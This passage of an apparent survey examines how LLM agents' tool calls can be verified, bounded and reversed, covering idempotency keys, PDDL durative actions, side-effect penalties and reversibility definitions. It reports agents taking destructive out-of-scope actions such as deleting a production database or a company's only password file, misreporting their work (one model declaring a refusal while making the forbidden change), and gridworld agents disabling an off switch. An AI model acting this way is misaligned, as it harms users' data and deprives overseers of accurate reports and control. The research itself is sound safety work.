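*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) shows how easily the confusion arises. It sorts agents' actions into four classes and calls the first "idempotent". It defines this class as actions that don't modify the world, but then gives the formula for idempotence, which a deletion also satisfies. Its examples (reading a file, querying a database, fetching a web page) are all read-only, so the word is probably just a poor choice. But when a user changes a request halfway through, the paper's algorithm undoes or compensates for actions in the other classes and skips the idempotent ones, on the grounds that there is nothing to undo. If a developer tagged `delete_file` as idempotent because it satisfies the formula, the agent would never try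 to restore the file.

Idempotence matters mostly when an agent gets no reply and must decide whether to try again. If the first deletion succeeded, the second may return "file not found", which can look like a failure even though the file is gone as intended. Idempotence also guarantees the same end state only if nothing else happens between the two calls. If a colleague uploads a new file under the old name before the agent retries, the second call deletes the colleague's work. The agent can prevent this by specifying in the call which version of the file to delete.

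Developers can make a naturally repeatable action such as a payment safe to retry by attaching an idempotency key, a string that identifies the intended operation. A server that has already handled a key ignores further requests with it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval:

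*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

If a customer intentionally orders the same gift voucher twice within the interval, the server will drop the second order. The server will also charge twice if a program recomputes the key for a retry after the interval has ended. A program can avoid both problems by generating one key for each intended purchase and storing it until the purchase is settled.

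Read-only calls can also have consequences. A flight search reveals to the airline where someone may be travelling, and what an agent reads can limit what it may properly do next. In some systems, reading a record can also trigger other operations. According to *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), a ServiceNow business rule can run whenever someone loads a record for viewing.

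### Delayed outcomes

A STRIPS action takes effect at once. *PDDL2.1* uses depositing a cheque as an example of a durative action, one that takes time. The deposit lasts three days and changes the balance at the end, and other actions may use the account in the meantime.

The description of a durative action attaches a time to each condition and effect. Conditions can apply at the start, at the end or throughout, while effects can occur only at the start or the end. For example, when a crane loads a truck, it picks up the cargo at the start, the truck must stay in place throughout, and the cargo is in the truck at the end. For `book(14C)`, the hold would end and the money would be spent at the start, the flight would have to remain on the schedule throughout, and the ticket number would appear at the end.

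Fox and Long recommend a cautious convention for resources: subtract what an action uses when it starts, and add what it produces when it ends. Agents that handle money could do the same. An agent would treat the 400 for a ticket as spent as soon as it calls `book`, regardless of when the bank collects it, and would not treat the 340 from a cancellation as available until it arrives.

*The Case for Durative Actions* (2011), a commentary on PDDL2.1, objects that real effects also occur partway through an action. A modeller can split the action into shorter ones, but the commentary calls this cumbersome and adds that the agent may not control the parts separately. The objection applies well to tool calls. An agent that starts a five-step database migration may be unable to pause it after the second step, though each step has its own effects. PDDL2.1 also does not model actions that fail midway.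 A plan that breaks a condition is invalid, and the language does not define the resulting state of the world.

#### Changes that the agent does not make

In PDDL2.1, nothing changes unless the agent acts. PDDL2.2 relaxed this with timed initial literals, which are facts that become true or false at times known in advance. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* gives the example of a shop that opens at time 9 and closes at time 20, whatever the planner does. Check-in deadlines and office hours can be represented the same way.

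The 24-hour hold doesn't fit, because the time at which it lapses depends on when the agent placed it, and booking the seat prevents the lapse altogether. It needs PDDL+, which Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, designed for changes that the world initiates. A process changes a number continuously while its condition holds, and an event happens by itself as soon as its condition becomes true. Their main example is a planetary lander whose battery charges and drains as the sun rises and sets. The hold takes one process and one event:

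```
(:process ageing
  :parameters (?x - seat)
  :precondition (held ?x)
  :effect (increase (age ?x) (* #t 1)))

(:event lapse
  :parameters (?x - seat)
  :precondition (and (held ?x) (>= (age ?x) 24))
  :effect (and (not (held ?x)) (free ?x)))
```

The action `hold_seat` makes (held ?x) true and sets the age to zero. The process then increases the age as time passes (`#t` is the elapsed time, here in hours), and the event frees the seat when the age reaches 24. If the agent books or releases the seat first, (held ?x) becomes false, which stops the process and prevents the event.

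A PDDL+ plan lists only the agent's own actions, so a reviewer has to derive the lapse from the model. Fox and Long also note that a plan may reach its goal while a process is still running. For example, an agent that rents a server to run one calculation can deliver the answer and leave the server running at an hourly charge.

#### Accepted jobs and triggered automations

Some tools return before the work is done. A tool asked to export all bookings may return "accepted" and a job number within a second, while the file may appear an hour later or never. The immediate effect is a queued job, and the file is a possible later effect, so a plan that reads the file in the next step will fail.

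Automations add delays that the tool's own developer may not know about. On ServiceNow, a business rule can run before a record is written (and may alter it), immediately after the write, or later in the background. In *Reasoning About Actions*, Thielscher distinguishes steady constraints, which always hold, from stabilizing ones, which the world may violate briefly before it settles. A rule that blocks bookings without a customer can be steady, but one that a background program enforces is at best stabilizing. An agent that reads the record before that program has run will see a state that is about to change.

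A description therefore needs at least three more fields for each delayed outcome: when to expect it, how to confirm it and what cancels it. The entries below are for the travel agency and use invented times.

| Delayed outcome | Expected time | How to confirm it | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hold on 14C lapses | 24 hours after `hold_seat` | Read the status of the hold | `book` or `release_seat` |
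| The airline issues a ticket number | Within 10 minutes of `book` | Read the booking until the number appears | `cancel`, if it arrives first |
| The refund of 340 arrives | Within 5 days of `cancel` | Check the customer's account | Nothing the agent can do |
| The export file appears | Within an hour of the request | Query the job number, then open the file | A request to stop the job |
| An automation tells the hotel that the guest is not coming | The night after `cancel` | Read the automation's log | An administrator suspends the automation |

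The expected time should come with a latest time, after which the agent stops waiting and reports a problem. Without a latest time, the agent can't tell an outcome that is still pending from one that will never happen. The cancellation field is equally important because it shows how long a mistake remains easy to reverse. For example, Railway waits 48 hours before making a deletion final, and a user who knows this can still prevent the loss during that time.

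### Why a successful reply does not show that the effect occurred

Mansoor and colleagues distinguish a tool's response channel, which carries its reply, from its effect channel, which carries its effect on the world. They call a tool atomic if its reply accurately reflects the change in the world. Many tools are not atomic. For example, a server may complete a payment and then lose the connection, so the agent receives an error even though the payment went through. A batch update may change only 40 of 50 records and still return a success code. A new record may exist but not yet appear in the copy of the database that the agent reads.

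An action can also return a success code after making the wrong change. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines a silent failure as an action that takes effect on the wrong target without raising any signal. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database received no error, because the deletion worked. An agent's own report can also be wrong. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that produced computer-aided designs in a single attempt declared themselves done 153 times out of 156, and only about 64% of those declarations were correct.

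The remedy is to check whether the intended effect occurred. Mansoor and colleagues give each action a postcondition, a test that is true only if all the expected effects are present. For an invoice, the test requires that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. Testing only that the row exists would pass a half-written record. The test returns true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the program waits and checks again, since the change may not be visible yet. If the tool's reply is ambiguous, the program runs this test and retries the action only if the effect is absent.

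They tested this in a simulation where Gemini Flash-Lite was the agent and had two tasks: activating a customer account (which includes sending exactly one welcome message) and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the server had received them, and other faults were common. The table compares an agent that retried without checking with one that checked first, over 25 runs each.

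| Task, highest fault level | Task success | Runs with a duplicated action |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The invoice results show why success rates alone are misleading. The agent that simply retried nearly always reached the right final state, but it wrote something twice in three quarters of its runs. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because that agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Across all fault levels, four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant.

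In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time. The full method, which retried after a failed check, succeeded about 72% of the time and produced slightly more duplicates (28% against 20%). The gap may well be noise, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. Each retry adds another chance of a fault, and a check that reads out-of-date data can trigger an unnecessary retry.

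Checks of this kind need someone to write the postcondition, which a program can't derive from the input schema. The most general check is to read a record back after writing it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) lists this as the check for ignored writes, but its experiments did not cover it.

Checking even a complete postcondition shows only that the world is in the intended state, not that the agent's call caused it. Suppose `book(14C)` times out, and the check finds that the customer has a ticket for 14C. A colleague may have booked it by telephone a moment earlier. Who booked it makes no difference to whether the agent should retry. But if the agent later has to undo its own work, it will cancel a ticket it never bought, unless the booking carries the identifier of the call that created it.

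## Side effects: deciding what an action should not disturb

An action's side effects are the changes it makes outside its purpose. A full list of an action's changes does not settle which side effects are acceptable. For example, every flight booking discloses the customer's date of birth to the airline. Cancelling the customer's hotel while booking the flight would also be a side effect, but a much less welcome one.

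A list of things the agent must leave alone, like a list of preconditions, is never complete. A developer could forbid changes to hotels, contact details and other people's bookings, and the agent could still switch off the customer's flight alerts. A check can also target the right harm and fail to detect it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes safety benchmark checks that researchers wrote before any agent had caused harm. A check that covers only one destination path misses the same harm when the agent causes it by another route.

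A ban on all irreversible changes would be shorter, but it forbids too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that could break a vase by taking the shortest path across a room with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be put back together, but only the vase is worth protecting. They worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward instead of imposing a ban:

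*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline state *s*′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. The designer has to choose a measure of deviation and a baseline, but doesn't have to mention vases or eggs.

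### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by the options an agent has lost. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In its simplest, undiscounted form this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from *x* to *y*, so it is 1 or 0 if nothing is left to chance. The relative reachability penalty averages the losses over the set *S* of all states:

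*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max( *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0 )

A state that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now adds to the penalty. A newly reachable state adds nothing.

Suppose the flight booking has only four states. The agent can move back and forth between A (seat free) and B (seat held). It can also go from B to C (booked) and from C to D (cancelled, with the fee lost), but it cannot leave D. The baseline is A.

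| State | Customer's balance | States still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: seat free | 1,000 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| B: seat held | 1,000 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| C: booked | 600 | C, D | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| D: cancelled | 940 | D | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Cancelling returns 340 to the customer but raises the penalty from 0.5 to 0.75, because the measure counts lost options rather than harm. If the customer is ill and can't travel, cancelling is still clearly the right thing to do.

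The penalty also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If we split D into "refund pending" and "refund paid", there are five states, and the penalty for booking falls from 0.5 to 0.4 although the booking is the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but the designer would again need information about what matters, which the general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

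A discounted version multiplies reachability by a factor γ below 1 for each step needed to reach a state, so a slow return counts as a partial loss. With γ = 0.9, holding the seat incurs a penalty of 0.025, because A is now one step away.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It would assign the maximum penalty of 1 to both C and D, so an agent that had already booked could do further damage without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time. A box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take a short route by pushing the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Neither push could be undone exactly, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The agent took the short route with the simpler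 measure, whichever baseline was used, and the longer route with relative reachability.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the effect on goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might have to do. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of kind *i* that the agent can still collect if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) then uses

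penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) |

*r*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The number λ plays the same role as β.

In the flight example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is a high final balance. The agent can still end with 1,000 from A or B, and with 940 from C or D. Booking therefore reduces the attainable balance by 60, not 400, because the agent could cancel. Cancelling does not change it, since the refund was already attainable. If we add the goal that the customer has a ticket, cancelling is penalized. Whether an action is penalized therefore depends on which auxiliary goals the designer picks.

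The designer may not need to choose the reward functions used to measure side effects carefully. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their gridworlds. They attribute this to overlap between goals. Breaking a factory's equipment, for instance, interferes with nearly everything anyone might want to do in the factory, including the designer's real but unknown goal.

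Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent that is about to be switched off. Disabling the switch would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising gains also gives the agent less reason to make welcome changes. A travel agent that talked the airline into waiving its cancellation fee would be penalised for the extra 60 it made attainable.

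### Choosing a baseline

The baseline matters at least as much as the measure. One possible baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, which encourages it to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the plate, but with this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, it took the sushi off the belt. Our travel agent might likewise hold seat 14D to stop another customer from buying it.

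Undoing an agent's work can also have side effects. In database experiments from *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row someone else had added to the table in the meantime.

The inaction baseline, the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted, avoids penalizing the agent for other people's changes but gives it a reason to undo its own success. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. (Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this because moving the vase was reversible and incurred no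 penalty.) Similarly, an agent rewarded for renewing a hold on a seat just before it lapsed could release the seat afterwards.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. In the flight example, booking incurs a penalty of 0.5 and cancelling adds 0.25, because cancelling from C loses only one more option, C itself.

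This baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent schedules some files for deletion at midnight. The files are still there right after the call, and at midnight they disappear whatever the agent does then, so no step incurs a penalty. The remedy is to project both branches forward and compare the futures. The choice of comparison can change the penalty greatly. Turner and colleagues work out a case where disabling an off switch incurs a penalty of 1 under the one-step comparison, but 1/(1 − γ) under a comparison with being switched off, which is 250 with their usual γ of 0.996.

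Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, an agent halfway through a database migration might corrupt a table without penalty if stopping would have left the table unusable anyway.

Turner and colleagues tested the choices in five gridworlds. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet that is on its way to someone. Every agent in the table that has a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

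| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
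| AUP, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

This doesn't show that goals are a better basis than states, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. One result also depends on tuning. Krakovna and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty for each gridworld and found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the off switch alone.

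### From gridworlds to tool calls

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. A single flight with 180 seats, each free, held or booked, has 3¹⁸⁰ states, or about 10⁸⁶. The agent also can't observe most of a business's systems. For that reason, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that these measures are hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments.

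*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in reinforcement learning and penalises only negative changes, so the off-switch objection applies to its penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences but replaces the *Q*-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, so nobody has to enumerate states.

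Most researchers who test agents with tools have taken a simpler approach. Someone declares what may change during a particular task, and a program looks for changes outside that declaration. This turns the original problem around, because the permitted changes usually make a short list even though the forbidden ones don't. If Δ is the set of actual changes, *P* the permitted ones and *I* the ones to ignore, such as timestamps, then

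unexplained changes = Δ ∖ (*P* ∪ *I*)

For `book(14C)`, *P* contains the end of the hold, the new booking, the ticket number and the fall in the balance from 1,000 to 600. If the customer's email address has also changed, the program reports it, even though nobody wrote a rule against changing it.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this rule to 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It saves every table before and after a run, and any unexplained change fails the task, even if the agent did everything else correctly. Using the starting state as the baseline is harmless here because nobody else writes to the agent's copy. The copies leave out notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to the evaluation. This omission matters because an unwanted message to 50 colleagues is one of the more likely side effects of a calendar tool.

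*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark that compares an agent's successful write calls with an authorised set instead of comparing states. A thorough test would use both methods, because comparing states would miss that an agent deleted a file and then recreated it, while a log of the agent's calls omits the indirect effects that workflows add.

### What the benchmarks found

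SABench has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that satisfied the user's goal included an unauthorised write. The second figure overstates how often agents fulfil a clear request but also make an unauthorised write. In 45 tasks the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the description. On those tasks, any write before a clarifying question counted as a violation, while the goal automatically counted as satisfied. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write. Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes, from 5.5% of all runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

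These figures measure how often agents cross a declared boundary, and reasonable people could draw that boundary elsewhere. In one SABench task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting that includes external partners, and sending them the new time counts as a violation, though many human assistants would consider it part of the job. Counting only writes visible outside the organisation halves the overall rate to 7.6%.

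Ordinary checks of task success can miss almost all the damage agents cause. In one task from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), agents had to stop and wait for a board's approval before making a change. In the main test of three models, 20 runs caused damage, meaning an irreversible change outside the task's scope. (Khurdi includes changes that bypass a required approval, even if someone could reset the field.) In 18 of those runs, the agent left the change's status alone and edited something else, such as its description or implementation plan. The environment's checker examined only the fields named in the goal, so it scored all 18 as successes. Across all seven models that caused damage on this task, it missed 19 of 39 cases. The agents' own accounts were also unreliable, as in 12 of 16 runs Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused.

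Khurdi also found that no task led to damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. The tasks were designed to provoke damage, so these rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary work.

#### Where the declared scope comes from

A benchmark's scope is written in advance by a researcher, but in everyday use the agent often has to infer the scope from a sentence or two. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with pairs of prompts identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes an old file that holds the only copy of the company's passwords.

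Qu and colleagues see the effect as a flaw in benchmarks that spell out the scope, since these test whether an agent can read a boundary, not whether it can infer one. The same result gives anyone deploying an agent a reason to state the scope, though an agent can still ignore it, as the PocketOS agent ignored its written rules. The surrounding software also made a large difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5% depending on the model and prompt, against 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. The study's out-of-scope actions include reading sensitive files, which no comparison of states would detect.

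A stated scope can be wrong. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) listed protected objects instead of permitted changes. They marked every fiftieth record in the production data as under legal hold and counted a loss only if the database's own recovery tools could not restore it. In 215 of the 392 trials with such a loss, only a backup copy of the orders table was lost. In one of the tasks that led to this, the user named the five tables that the application used and told the agent to remove anything else. An agent that deleted the backup was following that instruction, so a program that checked its changes against the instruction would not have flagged the deletion.

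Some changes that nobody requested are necessary for the task, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore separates "necessary-collateral" actions from scope expansion and destructive shortcuts. It also excuses scope expansion if the action is reversible and the agent discloses both what it did and how to revert it.

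#### Counting changes and weighing them

The number of unexplained changes is a poor measure of their importance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents created unrequested files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, but many of these were test scripts or drafts that a user could delete. Khurdi does grade severity, but by the type of tool rather than the number of records, so a run that reassigned 189 support cases outside its scope received the lowest grade, the same as a run that reassigned one. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in the simpler reachability measure, which scores one broken vase the same as a hundred.

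In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort an agent's unnecessary calls by kind. They re-scored logged runs of 11 open models on a popular function-calling benchmark, counting unrequested destructive calls separately from duplicate writes, redundant reads and failed calls. The unrequested destructive calls lowered the leading model's score by 14.5 points. To decide which functions were destructive, they asked two people and two language models to label 49 functions that change state. All four agreed on 38 of them. Both models counted overwriting a file's contents as deletion, but neither person did.

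## Reversibility as a formal property

Under the earlier definition, a call is reversible in a state *s* if some available sequence of actions *g* gives *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*. A developer who labels a whole tool "reversible" makes a broader claim, since agents will call the tool in many states. The label might mean that there is some undo sequence for each of those states, or that the same sequence works for all of them.

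Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a general framework that separates these claims, and Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, state the two definitions side by side. Let *S* be a set of states in which the agent can take the action. The action is reversible in *S* if

∀*s* ∈ *S* ∃*g* : *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*

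and uniformly reversible in *S* if

∃*g* ∀*s* ∈ *S* : *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*

Reversibility alone lets *g* vary with *s*. Uniform reversibility requires a single *g*, which planning researchers call a reverse plan.

Chrpa and colleagues use the example of a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can always return by that detour, so the drive is uniformly reversible in every state. If a truck may enter a location only when that location is free, the detour works only when C is free, so the drive is uniformly reversible only in those states.

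### From reverse plans to undoability

The subject grew out of work on agents whose plans go wrong partway through. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, imagine a shopper who mistakenly takes a more expensive milk from the shelf and won't be able to pay for it. If she notices before she reaches the till, she can put the milk back, take the right one and carry on with her plan.

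In another of their examples, a robot throws a block from location L towards another location, but its aim is poor and the block may land anywhere. Carrying the block back to L reverses the throw wherever the block landed. One carry can also reverse a series of throws and carries of the same block, which takes fewer steps than undoing them one at a time. Similarly, an agent that has made 20 edits to a file is better off restoring a saved copy than reversing each edit.

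The throw is easy to reverse partly because the action names L, the block's old location, as one of its arguments. Most tool calls name only the new value. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), by the same researchers, describes the resulting difficulty. To undo something, an agent has to plan a way back to an earlier state, but unlike an ordinary planner, which knows its goal, it generally doesn't know what that state was.

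Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, developed a practical test. They call an action undoable if the agent can undo it in every reachable state where it applies, and universally undoable if the same is true of every state where it applies, including states that can never occur. The difference matters even for `hold_seat(14C)`, which deletes free(14C) and adds held(14C). Take the absurd state in which the seat is both free and held:

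*s* = {free(14C), held(14C)}

Holding the seat gives {held(14C)}, and releasing it then gives {free(14C)}, which is not *s*. The action is therefore undoable but not universally undoable. A developer can repair the proof by adding an invariant, which is a statement that is true in every reachable state. Here the invariant is that no seat is both free and held.

Universal undoability is still worth testing for because it holds whatever state the agent starts from. A proof about reachable states depends on knowing which states can arise, and in a business system a new automation or careless data import may create states the developer had ruled out.

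Undoing an action may take several steps. In a planning problem about air travel, Daum and colleagues undo a flight by refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. The steps needed may also depend on the circumstances. If a satellite switches off an instrument, switching it back on loses the calibration. The satellite then has to turn towards a calibration target to recalibrate the instrument, and how it turns depends on where it was pointing.

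The undo plan can look up the satellite's direction because switching off the instrument didn't change it. Daum and colleagues call such facts environment variables. The plan can't look up the old values of overwritten variables, which are facts that the action sets without requiring a particular value beforehand:

overwritten(*a*) = add(*a*) ∪ (del(*a*) ∖ pre(*a*))

The test creates a separate planning problem for each combination of old values, up to 2ᵏ problems for *k* overwritten facts. In effect, this gives the planner the old values. An agent trying to undo a real call isn't given them, so this formula also specifies what a program should save before the call.

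Daum and colleagues also define a more lenient property, rectifiability, which requires only that the agent can reach a state where everything true before the action is true again, whatever else is also true. This makes sense if no goal or precondition ever requires a fact to be false, but it fits agents badly. `email_customer` adds the fact that the customer knows something and deletes nothing, so it counts as rectifiable without any further action, even if the agent emailed a secret to the wrong person.

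### The notification example

Suppose the travel agency adds a tool, `notifications_on`, that turns on a customer's flight alerts. It has no precondition, so the agent can call it whether the alerts are off or already on.

| Alerts before the call | Alerts after the call | What restores the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Turn the alerts off |
| On | On | Do nothing |

Each state has a sequence that restores it, so the action is reversible in both. It is not uniformly reversible, because both calls end in the same state. A fixed sequence of deterministic actions leads from that state to only one result, which cannot be "off" for one customer and "on" for another. In general, if *f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂), then any *g* that reversed both calls would give

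*s*₁ = *g*(*f*(*s*₁)) = *g*(*f*(*s*₂)) = *s*₂

so the two states would have to be the same.

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) describes such states as ones that "collapse" into one. It proves that if an action changes a variable that its precondition doesn't mention, no single procedure is guaranteed to reverse the action in every state. Developers can apply this test just by reading an action's description. `notifications_on` fails the test, but a version that required the alerts to be off would pass, because turning them off would always undo it.

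The call destroys one bit of information, namely whether the alerts were on. Undoing an action that merges *k* states into one requires recovering log₂ *k* bits. If the agent deletes or overwrites a file, those bits can amount to the file's entire contents.

Prior-state capture supplies the missing information. Before calling `notifications_on`, a program reads the setting and saves it. The two cases then end in different states, one with the alerts on and "off" in the record, the other with the alerts on and "on" in the record. A single procedure, "set the alerts to the saved value", now restores both. (Strictly speaking, the record is itself a new fact, so the program should delete it after the undo or leave it out of the comparison.)

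The record will be wrong if a customer turns the alerts off between the read and the call. If a customer changes the setting after the call, restoring the saved value would override that change.

Some actions can be undone without saving the earlier value. Adding one loyalty point is uniformly reversible because subtracting one restores any earlier total. Setting the total to 50 is not, since every earlier total becomes 50. Even addition loses information if the scheme caps customers at 100 points, because customers who had 99 and 100 both end up with 100.

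The definitions have an awkward consequence for retries. Suppose a call is idempotent, so *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), and suppose one sequence *g* reverses it in every state, including *f*(*s*). Applying *g* to both sides gives

*f*(*s*) = *s*

so the call changed nothing. An idempotent call that does change something therefore can't have a reverse plan that works everywhere. Developers like idempotent tools because agents can safely repeat them, but these are the tools for which an undo depends on saved state.

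Knowing the earlier state is also not enough to restore it. Daum and colleagues mention that stopping and restarting a cloud server may overwrite properties that the provider's API offers no way to set again. An administrator with a complete record of those properties could still be unable to restore them. Similarly, an agent that emails a customer knows that the customer had not read the message before, but it cannot restore that state once the customer has read it.

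### Actions with uncertain results

If an action can have several results, a fixed undo sequence may not fit the one that occurs. Researchers therefore replace the sequence with a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the current state. Med and colleagues distinguish weak from strong reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if, after every possible result, the policy has some chance of restoring the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the policy is guaranteed to restore that state eventually.

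In their example, someone airs a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window may break it, and nobody can repair it. Airing the room is weakly reversible, because the window may close safely, but not strongly reversible. Now suppose the window can break only in a draught, which requires the door to be open. The person can close the door first, trying again if it doesn't shut, and then close the window without risk. Airing the room is now strongly reversible, although the action is the same.

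Weak reversibility can be almost useless in practice. Med and colleagues give the example of a machine that resets bowling pins. The reset is weakly reversible because rolling a ball could knock down the same pins as before, but no player would rely on this. In a tool description, "reversible" without qualification should therefore mean strongly reversible.

Even the strong guarantee assumes fairness, which means that if the agent keeps repeating an action, every possible result will eventually occur. The assumption fails if a hidden condition determines the result, for example if a shop has discontinued the item that the agent keeps trying to put back in its basket.

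#### The cost of getting back

A guaranteed way to reverse an action can also cost too much to use. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give each action a cost and ask whether the agent can reverse an action within a budget *k*. For weak reversibility, they find the lowest-cost route back from each possible result and use the highest of these costs. For strong reversibility, they use the cost of the highest-cost route that the policy might take.

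Their example is an agent that shops online. Returning an item costs 10, and every other action costs 1. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, the action either succeeds or fails because the item has become unavailable. If it succeeds, the agent can remove the item, and if it fails, the agent can search for the item again. Either action returns the agent to its previous state at a cost of 1, so adding an item is strongly reversible within a budget of 1.

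Placing an order is different. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it to the cart, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item first, which brings the total to 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. The strong budget is infinite, because adding the item may fail any number of times, and each failure requires another search and another attempt. Canonaco and colleagues prove that a strong policy has a finite worst-case cost only if it contains no loop of this kind. They suggest that an agent should consider asking a person before it takes an action with no acceptable strong budget.

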